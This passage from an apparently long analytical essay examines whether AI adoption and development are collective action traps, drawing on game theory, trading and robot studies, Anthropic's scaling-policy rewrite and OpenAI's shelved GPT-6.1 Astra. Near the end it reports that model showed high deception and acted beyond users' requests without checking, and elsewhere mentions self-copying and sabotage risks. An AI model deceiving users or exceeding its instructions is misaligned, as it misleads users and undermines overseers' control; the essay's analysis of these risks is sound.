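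It is unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. We can therefore learn little from its choices about what a player who understood the incentives would do.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) and Katja Grace, in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), objected that talk of a race can help create one. A company that keeps hearing that its rivals will never slow down has a reason to speed up, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters believe, and that racing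 makes opponents more likely to race. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit, as their own method does, can be self-fulfilling.

Others reply that the incentives are real, whatever people say about them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses reduces its own capability and so becomes less secure, whether or not the rival pauses. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster, so caution can never benefit a state. The paper justifies this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a more distant one. A government could disagree with that judgement about the payoffs.

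*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does include such a term. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they think the harm would be large enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but they concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited.

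The way people talk about competition matters more in some games than in others. Agency A lost 30 of its 50 contracts because B charged less, and describing the competition differently would not have brought them back. But in the assurance game, A holds back only if it is at least 87% sure that B will too. If A is 90% sure and a newspaper series about ruthless competition lowers that to 80%, A automates, which gives B good reason to automate as well. The objection is strongest for rivals who would rather hold back together but don't quite trust each other.

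Dasdan proves that if accelerating is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, making it the dominant strategy, then every actor accelerates and all of them end up worse off. Whether AI developers are in that position is a factual question that the theorem doesn't answer. Dasdan suggests that fear of elimination often makes accelerating dominant, because an actor who holds back while others advance may not survive. But that fear gives an actor a reason to race only if the others race, which is also true in an assurance game.

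Dasdan's examples have this gap too. He lists bank runs as a case of dominance because depositors gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw. But a depositor has no need to rush when everyone else leaves their money in the bank, so a bank run is closer to an assurance game. He also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game between distrustful enemies would produce that escalation, and nobody saw what either side would have done if the other had stopped.

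### What to watch for

The clearest sign of whether an actor faces a prisoner's dilemma is what it does once its rivals have verifiably held back. If that doesn't settle the question, its support for or opposition to a rule that binds everyone can help.

| Game | If rivals race | If rivals have verifiably held back | An enforceable rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Wants it |
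| Assurance game | Races | Holds back | Accepts it, but may not need it |
| No trap | Holds back | Holds back | Has little use for it |
| Deadlock | Races | Races | Opposes it |

A company can have more than one motive for holding back or supporting a rule. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it may match its rivals' restraint because it fears retaliation, so a useful test is whether it still holds back when nobody can catch it. It may also support a rule because the rule would burden smaller competitors more. The hockey players' secret ballots are better evidence of what they wanted than a public statement would have been.

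In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team takes more precautions as its lead grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that is far enough ahead stops and waits. So if a company with a long lead keeps cutting corners, pressure from its closest rival doesn't explain it well.

Companies rarely hold back in a way that rivals can verify, so there is usually no chance to observe the most useful thing, which is how companies respond when a rival does. A company can try to find out by holding back slightly, letting its rivals check, and seeing whether they follow. Holding back slightly costs little, as in the layoff model.

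## What evidence shows that firms delegate because their rivals do?

To support the idea of a trap, evidence must show that firms adopt AI because of their rivals, which is much harder than showing that they adopt it. Companies seldom hold back to see whether their rivals will follow, so evidence about their motives has to come from other sources. In the layoff model's example, each of the seven firms automates 65% of its tasks, but a single owner of all seven would still automate 35% because the machines are cheaper. More than half of the automation would therefore happen without any rivalry.

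If one firm automates after a rival does, that doesn't prove the rival's decision caused it, either. When the price of an AI system drops, two translation agencies may buy it in the same month, and each might have done so without the other. The second may also have learned from the first that the system works. And a firm in a prisoner's dilemma may automate before any of its rivals, because automating is the more profitable choice whatever they do. It therefore also helps to check whether firms profit by taking business from their rivals and lose money when their rivals automate.

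### A race over stale prices

The best measurements come from automated trading. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people still handled most transactions in financial markets. Today the major markets are almost entirely electronic, and some trading firms compete mainly on how fast their computers react.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 10,000 shares of a London fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at £100.00 each. Then the price of contracts on the index's future value jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth £100.05. The firm rushes to cancel its outdated offer while other firms rush to accept it. If the exchange processes another firm's message first, that firm gains £500 at the seller's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage. All the firms have seen the same news, so winning takes speed and hardly any judgement.

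Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the way exchanges work. An exchange accepts messages at any instant and processes them one at a time, so even if six firms react at the same moment with identical equipment, one of them has to come first. In a hypothetical case, these six firms compete for prizes worth £600,000 a year and win £100,000 each. A faster connection costs £60,000 a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes £540,000. If all six buy it, they are level again and make £40,000 each. A firm that doesn't buy it when others do wins nothing. Each firm therefore does best by buying the connection whatever the others do, and together they spend £360,000 a year to share the same prizes as before. An early draft of the paper describes the contest as "a prisoner's dilemma built directly into the market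 design".

Trading firms have paid for microwave links between markets, undersea cables, and property next to exchanges or even on their roofs. They almost certainly did this to keep ahead of rivals, because a head start of a few millionths of a second would be worth nothing if no rival were almost as fast.

Ordinary market data cannot show how often firms race, because they leave out the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got around this by using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange, including the notices that told the losers they had failed. Britain's financial regulator obtained the data, about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went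 after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. For the 100 largest companies they found:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per company's shares per day | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |

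A blink lasts at least ten thousand times as long as that winning margin, so no person could take part. The margin is so small that luck decides some races even between computers. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small prizes add up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race. Firms that post prices expect to lose some races, so they widen the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. For every £1 million that investors trade outside races, the winners of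 races make about £53, while those investors pay roughly £310 in spread. Aquilina and colleagues therefore calculate that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17% cheaper for investors.

The races explain why firms that already trade by computer keep paying for faster computers, but not why those firms replaced human traders. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move to electronic markets has on the whole made trading cheaper, which would have been enough reason to replace them.

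A firm that stays out of the race may still survive. The six firms that race most won 82% of the races, but the other participants had posted 58% of the offers that winners accepted. In the study's model, a slow firm that posts prices loses every race over its own offers and still breaks even. Fast firms can earn money by posting prices or by trading against other firms' outdated ones, so the spread between buying and selling prices settles where both are equally profitable. That spread is just wide enough to cover the slow firm's losses.

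### Why exchanges keep the race going

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then processes them together at a single price. A firm that is ten microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rival gains from its speed only if the news breaks in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both firms' messages arrive before the auction. If several firms do catch a stale offer, the highest bid wins instead of the earliest. In the London example, they would bid the price up from £100.00 towards £100.05, and the firm that made the offer would avoid most of its £500 loss.

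Large exchanges have not taken up the idea. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have little reason to, because they make their money from the race. American exchanges charge an average of a hundredth of a cent per share traded. But they also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, and these services brought the three main exchange groups between $675 million and $790 million in 2015. If that revenue grew 10% a year, a rate the economists consider conservative, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

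In their model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would win all the trading. American rules let any listed share trade on any exchange and steer orders to the best price, so customers would move at once to the exchange where nobody had to pay for the speed race. That exchange could charge for the improvement at first, but its rivals would soon copy it. Competition would then drive fees back to zero, and none of the exchanges could sell speed any more.

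Invented figures show how this affects the decision. Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed. If it switches, it earns $400 million a year until its rivals copy it and nothing after that. It values the same income 10% less for each year it has to wait, so not switching is worth $1 billion in total.

| Years before rivals copy | Value of switching ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
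| 2 | 760 |
| 3 | 1,084 |

The exchange switches only if it has about three years of exclusivity. A regulator could therefore start the change by granting exclusivity to the first exchange that adopts batch auctions, without ordering the others to do anything. Budish and colleagues call this a push. They contrast it with a mandate, which would also work, and with the hope that exchanges will fix the problem unprompted. Mary Jo White, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, expressed that hope in 2014, when she said she was wary of prescriptive rules and open to "competitive solutions".

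The exchanges are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by switching alone, but all would lose if they all switched. If the model is right, they have escaped the dilemma by keeping the old design. This is easier for them than for the firms in the layoff model, because there are only a few exchange groups and each can see immediately what design the others use. But the old design keeps traders racing each other, and investors pay for it. The exchanges' behavior so far fits the model, although they could also have kept the old design out of caution about a costly change to critical systems.

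### What happens when rivals buy robots

A contest measured in microseconds may be a poor guide to how an ordinary company decides whether to replace staff. Studies of industrial robots are more relevant, although they cover earlier machines that did physical work in factories.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these were mostly large firms and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their employment grew by about 11% more than that of comparable firms that did not buy robots. This growth within the firms that bought robots does not show that robots create jobs overall.

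To see what happened to other firms, the economists compared firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products. A furniture maker that also sells metal parts, for instance, might compete with more robot users than one that sells only furniture. A rise of ten percentage points in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in its employment. The value it added to its materials fell by 2.1%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Both estimates give more weight to larger firms, and both declines shrink to about 1% when every firm counts equally.

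Across an industry, firms that bought robots gained fewer jobs than their competitors lost. A 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption, the average in the sample, was associated with a 3.2% decline in industry employment. That figure combines a 0.7% gain from firms' own adoption with a 3.9% loss from their competitors' adoption. The calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

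*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found a similar pattern in a survey that covered about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years and their employment by about 10%. If robot users came to make half of an industry's sales, firms without robots had 10% fewer jobs than if nobody had used robots, and were more likely to close.

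It is hard to know how much of this the robots caused. Better firms tend to buy robots first, and as Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) point out, these firms would often have developed differently from others anyway. A well-run factory might have taken customers from its rivals even without robots. Koch and colleagues tried to correct for this by following firms over time and giving more weight to robot users and non-users that looked similar beforehand. That method deals with differences the survey recorded, such as size and productivity, but not with an ambitious new manager who buys robots and hires a better sales team in the same year.

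If the estimates are roughly right, they describe the case in the agencies' payoff table where A keeps its people and B automates. Firms in that position do shrink, but losing 10% of their jobs when half the market automates is much milder than Agency A losing 30 of its 50 contracts.

These findings don't show that such losses push a firm into automating. The Spanish firms without robots shrank or closed, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that competition will displace those who resist than to the idea that owners automate under pressure. A firm that bought robots under pressure would no longer count as a firm without them, so the comparison cannot show how many did.

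*Robotizing to Compete?* (Bastos, Flach and Keller, 2023) found evidence that competition can discourage firms from automating rather than push them to do it. In the 1990s, the European Union and countries in Central and Eastern Europe cut the tariffs between them, which exposed Portuguese exporters to new competition in their foreign markets. Exporters that faced more of this competition tended to invest less in automation. Because the exporters had not chosen the tariff cuts, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between firms that chose robots and firms that didn't.

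The Portuguese result fits poorly with the layoff model, in which each firm automates more as the number of competitors grows. Scale may explain this, because a robot costs the same however many parts it makes, so a firm that is losing orders has less reason to buy one. Koch and colleagues found that robots raised productivity only at firms that exported, which suggests that a large market matters. Scale may matter less for AI systems, which a company can often rent by the month.

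Facing more competitors is also different from facing competitors that have automated. The newcomers in the Portuguese exporters' markets had gained better access to customers, but they did not necessarily have better machines. Bastos and colleagues therefore provide evidence against the general claim that competition drives automation, but they do not show how a firm responds when a rival cuts its costs by automating.

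### What is known about AI

There is plenty of evidence that companies are adopting AI, but adoption alone doesn't show that they are responding to their rivals. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary and that within a year most companies would "reach the same conclusion". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as a sign that firms are heading for the outcome in their model. But Dorsey didn't say that Block was following other companies when he predicted that they would do the same. Even a company with no competitors would save money by cutting jobs it no longer needed.

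Some firms have reasons to automate other than saving money or keeping up with rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention research from 2025 finding that companies under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI that automates work, but not in other information technology. Such a company may be trying to avoid trouble with its workforce, and it would have the same reason to automate if its competitors did not.

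Managers' statements are stronger evidence when the managers mention competitors, as the law firm leaders did when they said they feared being left behind. But a manager who wants to cut staff anyway has good reason to blame the competition. A secret ballot on a limit that applies to everyone, like the one the hockey players held, would be better evidence still.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) asks whether competition weakens ethical oversight inside the companies that build AI. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has people or procedures for ethical review, but they have little effect on what it does. This can happen even when the company is sincere, unlike ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

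The study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence by the company's ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, the ability of staff to raise concerns, and the outcome. Frimpong concludes that oversight at all four companies was more visible than powerful, and that competition left less time for review. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and, at OpenAI, the departure of safety researchers and the leadership crisis of 2023.

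Frimpong acknowledges that one person did all the coding, without interviews or internal records. The choice of companies is a bigger problem for inferring causes, because all four were selected for facing strong competition and having had a documented dispute over ethics or governance. The study includes no company with little competition for comparison, so it cannot show whether a monopolist would also dismiss employees who stood in the way of a product.

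The individual cases don't supply the missing evidence. Signs of conflict were less visible at Microsoft, but Frimpong still treats the company as an example of oversight under strain. Some of Meta's difficulties began before generative AI, the technology driving the competition that the study examines. A stronger study might compare how often one company's reviewers managed to delay a product in the months before and after a rival's launch.

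Two recent papers come with mathematics that could pass for measurement. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model investment funds that use similar AI systems to find patterns in prices. Each pattern offers some alpha, a return beyond what the risk alone would earn, but trading on it wears it away. The time it takes for a pattern to lose half its value is

h = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the pattern fades by itself and δ is the extra rate due to AI trading. With θ at 0.012 and no AI, a pattern takes about 58 months to lose half its value. With AI at 70% of institutions, the model gives 18 months, which makes δ about 0.027, more than twice θ. Once every fund uses AI, they all pay for it and none earns any alpha.

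That would be a collective action trap, but the paper contains no observations of funds falling into one. Meng and Chen report that simulated portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. They tuned these portfolios to resemble patterns in the holdings that American institutions report to regulators. They also cite an industry survey in which 91% of asset managers were using AI or planning to. This figure combines users with planners and doesn't show why either group chose AI.

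*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) builds rivalry into its model by assuming that people incur a penalty if they produce less than the average. When others use more AI and the average rises, each person therefore has a reason to use more too, and everyone in the model ends up relying on AI too much. This is a sound way to work out the effects of such a penalty, but it cannot show that real workplaces impose one.

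Fernández Domingos and Han's race game offers tentative evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe choice by making one themselves, but its players were competing for £2. A manager with a payroll, customers and a reputation to protect could behave quite differently.

The causal evidence that companies adopt AI because their rivals do is weak. The trading data leave little doubt that rivalry can drive firms to spend heavily on machines, but they come from a market where a tiny difference in speed decides who gets paid. The robot studies make it likely that a firm suffers when its competitors automate. Neither shows whether a company that would rather keep its workers decides it must automate with AI because a rival has.

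Researchers could test that step by adapting the French study. Suppose a government subsidises AI for small firms, and some larger firms compete mostly with subsidised rivals while others don't. The larger firms all pay full price, so if those with subsidised rivals adopted more AI, rivalry would be the likely reason. If they adopted less, as the Portuguese exporters did with automation, competition would be shrinking them instead of pushing them to automate. If both groups adopted AI at the same rate, the result would be harder to interpret, because in the layoff model a firm's best rate of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The researchers would then have to look at profits too.

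Companies that bring back human workers after disappointing results from AI could provide another test, if their rivals stay automated. If such a company keeps its customers and profits, competition wasn't forcing it to automate. If it loses customers to cheaper rivals even though its work has improved, it is in a similar position to Agency A.

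## What happened when single AI companies held back?

A company that brings back its human workers would show what a firm that uses AI loses by holding back. There is already some evidence for firms that build AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both publicly held back or promised to. Frontier developers are the kind of small group in which Olson thought voluntary restraint was possible. Their restraint also limits everyone else, because a firm can hand over only the work that the available models can do.

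### A promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. It defined these as disasters caused directly by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

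Each level came with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point, a wider margin than the fourfold gap between tests. If a warning came before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the warning was justified. If it was, they would resume only once the security was in place.

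Anthropic committed to hold back almost regardless of what its rivals did. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

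Anthropic soon broadened the exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace the broader clause to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but give their own views. In the May 2025 wording, the clause applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk from its models "would be small". It would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

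That reasoning applies to some dangers better than others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival has released one, a second adds little risk. But a model that might sabotage its owner's work adds risk regardless of what else is on the market. If each of five developers runs a separate 1% risk of such a disaster, the total risk is nearly 5%, yet each can truthfully call its own share small. Two developers with the same clause could also each cite the other as the reason for lowering their safeguards.

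The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

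The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In a simplified form, three of its four capability thresholds look like this:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
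| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Compress two years of AI progress into one | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks | Make the same argument for attackers backed by top states and for the company's own staff |

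Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation in the first row but makes no such forecast for the other two. The "much stronger security" in the second row is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. According to Williams and Freund, a developer at that level could stop hostile states from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match their precautions before going ahead. This second promise is a conditional commitment, a promise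 to hold back if named others do too.

A company loses little by delaying in both situations. A company with a long lead can stop for a while and stay ahead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and a company whose rivals are all careful gives up little by being careful too. A company loses a lot by delaying when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, but the policy doesn't require delay in that case.

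Being sure about every competitor at once is also hard. Suppose four rivals matter and Anthropic is 95% sure of each, independently of the others. It is then only 81% sure of all four, less than the 87% Agency A needed for its one rival in the assurance game.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if its rivals do or it has a clear lead. The default matters because Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and this uncertainty now favours going ahead rather than keeping the safeguards, as it did before.

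The rewrite did not weaken any safeguard already in use. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But every company can do that, so rivals and the public learn little from the statement.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

A theory of change is an account of who must do what, and why they would, for a recommendation to work. Anthropic (2026) also assessed the theory of change behind its original policy when it released version 3.0. It had hoped that the policy would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. Finally, it had hoped that governments would be helping to put the strictest safeguards in place by the time those safeguards were required.

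The first two hopes largely came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It switched them on in May 2025. Anthropic had estimated that the security standard alone would occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, and later called the overall cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and some companies added classifiers of their own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the same ideas.

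The thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models come out before the trials end. The company took precautions anyway, but because it was unsure how high the risk was, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

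Governments also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and paid more attention to competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its Security Level 5, which is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, as "currently not possible", and reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition explains only part of this. A developer with no rivals would find its test results just as hard to interpret, and it couldn't reach Security Level 5 today either, but it could wait without falling behind. Anthropic believed that others would move ahead if it waited. No one tested that belief, because the company withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The episode therefore shows what Anthropic, which had planned its finances around a possible pause, expected to lose by pausing, but not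 what it would have lost.

Anthropic's argument that a pause could make the world less safe also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. It may be more careful, but any company that wanted to keep selling its products would have a motive to believe the same about itself.

### Karnofsky's reasons and GovAI's reply

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, and his case for it is only partly about rivals. He thinks a public goal changes a company's behaviour when it is ambitious but achievable. Blocking misuse of the models was such a goal, and teams across Anthropic worked together to do it. But protecting model weights against the most capable states could have meant stopping development for years, and staff had no realistic plan to work towards. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare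 that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have alarmed anyone into action by pausing alone. With the evidence so ambiguous, he thinks Anthropic would have looked deluded and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and hire. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance.

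He also denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But companies would do that in either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. The difference is whether they would support an enforceable rule that applied to every company, which his description doesn't show.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive after studying it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its models added. Or it could admit that it probably would not pause, and publish more about the dangers. They prefer the third option. The company must now publish a roadmap of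 safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports must also cover unreleased models that pose significant additional risks.

They still see losses. A real pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not get the same reaction. Other companies may cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic could also have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability.

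Their most important objection is that if Anthropic is right that this is a collective action problem only strong regulation can solve, the company should have been campaigning harder for that regulation. As they note, Karnofsky had already said that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That is a reasonable forecast, but a frontier developer can influence whether it comes true. A hockey player who says he would wear a helmet if the league required it can at least vote for the rule. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly met the objection by proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, though he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

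The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as mainly a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This matters most if the developers are in an assurance game, because a company that has rewritten one promise gives its rivals less reason to rely on its next one, including a promise to match their precautions.

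### The race to the top

In a race to the top, one company's good practice leads competitors to adopt it, so the company that started it may no longer be at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

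This mechanism changes the payoffs because a company that holds back alone still loses sales but gains recruits its rivals wanted. If that gain is large enough, holding back is the better choice whatever the rivals do. In the translation agencies' prisoner's dilemma, Agency A would keep its translators against an automated competitor only if it gained more than $130,000 a year from its reputation. The effect should therefore be strongest where skilled people are scarce and care about the practice, as at frontier developers. A translation agency that competes mainly on price can expect to gain much less.

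Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence in raising other companies' standards, but that by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. He believes the record vindicates Anthropic overall, though he is judging his own company's strategy. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

The spread of safety policies is the best evidence for his view, but as with firms that automate after a rival does, the companies may have been responding to something else. Anthropic based its policy on a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, were already developing. It also drew on proposals from governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Some developers might have written similar policies without Anthropic's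 example, though perhaps later.

Writing a policy also takes little effort. The classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top, because they take work to build and sometimes block harmless requests. Amodei's account of hiring would be more convincing if it listed practices that rivals adopted after losing recruits, with dates. So far, there is no sign that one company's example led another to accept a long delay. If companies copy one another, they can also copy a retreat, which is Williams and Freund's worry about version 3.0.

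### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, following the 3 September release of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the release, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

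OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that would have made it easier to delegate work. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* ("GPT-6.2 Astra is finally here, from slides to engines"). OpenAI had planned to release a new top model in October, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. Between the two Astras, OpenAI also released two cheaper models from the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra, as Keverenge (2026) mentions in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

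OpenAI was still competitive afterwards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the company's own results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor and cost less than a third as much to run. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result leaves out nine tasks. Early reviews were less favorable. Keverenge reports that testers saw the model get stuck in unproductive loops and stop before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

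These figures put a rough limit on the time OpenAI lost but don't show how many customers it lost in those weeks. The new model's prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which could be a response to competition or a result of greater efficiency.

Holding the model back was also in OpenAI's own interest. A company that sells a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions can expect complaints, lost customers and perhaps lawsuits. OpenAI was in a similar position to the translation agencies when refunds made automating unprofitable. A harder test would be a model that pleased its customers but endangered everyone else. OpenAI also kept developing its models while it held this one back, so the decision is little evidence of what a company would lose by pausing development.

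### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's other prominent act of restraint was an attempt to limit how a customer used its models. It asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. This went further than the usual consequence of restraint, losing a customer, because the customer was a government and could punish the refusal.

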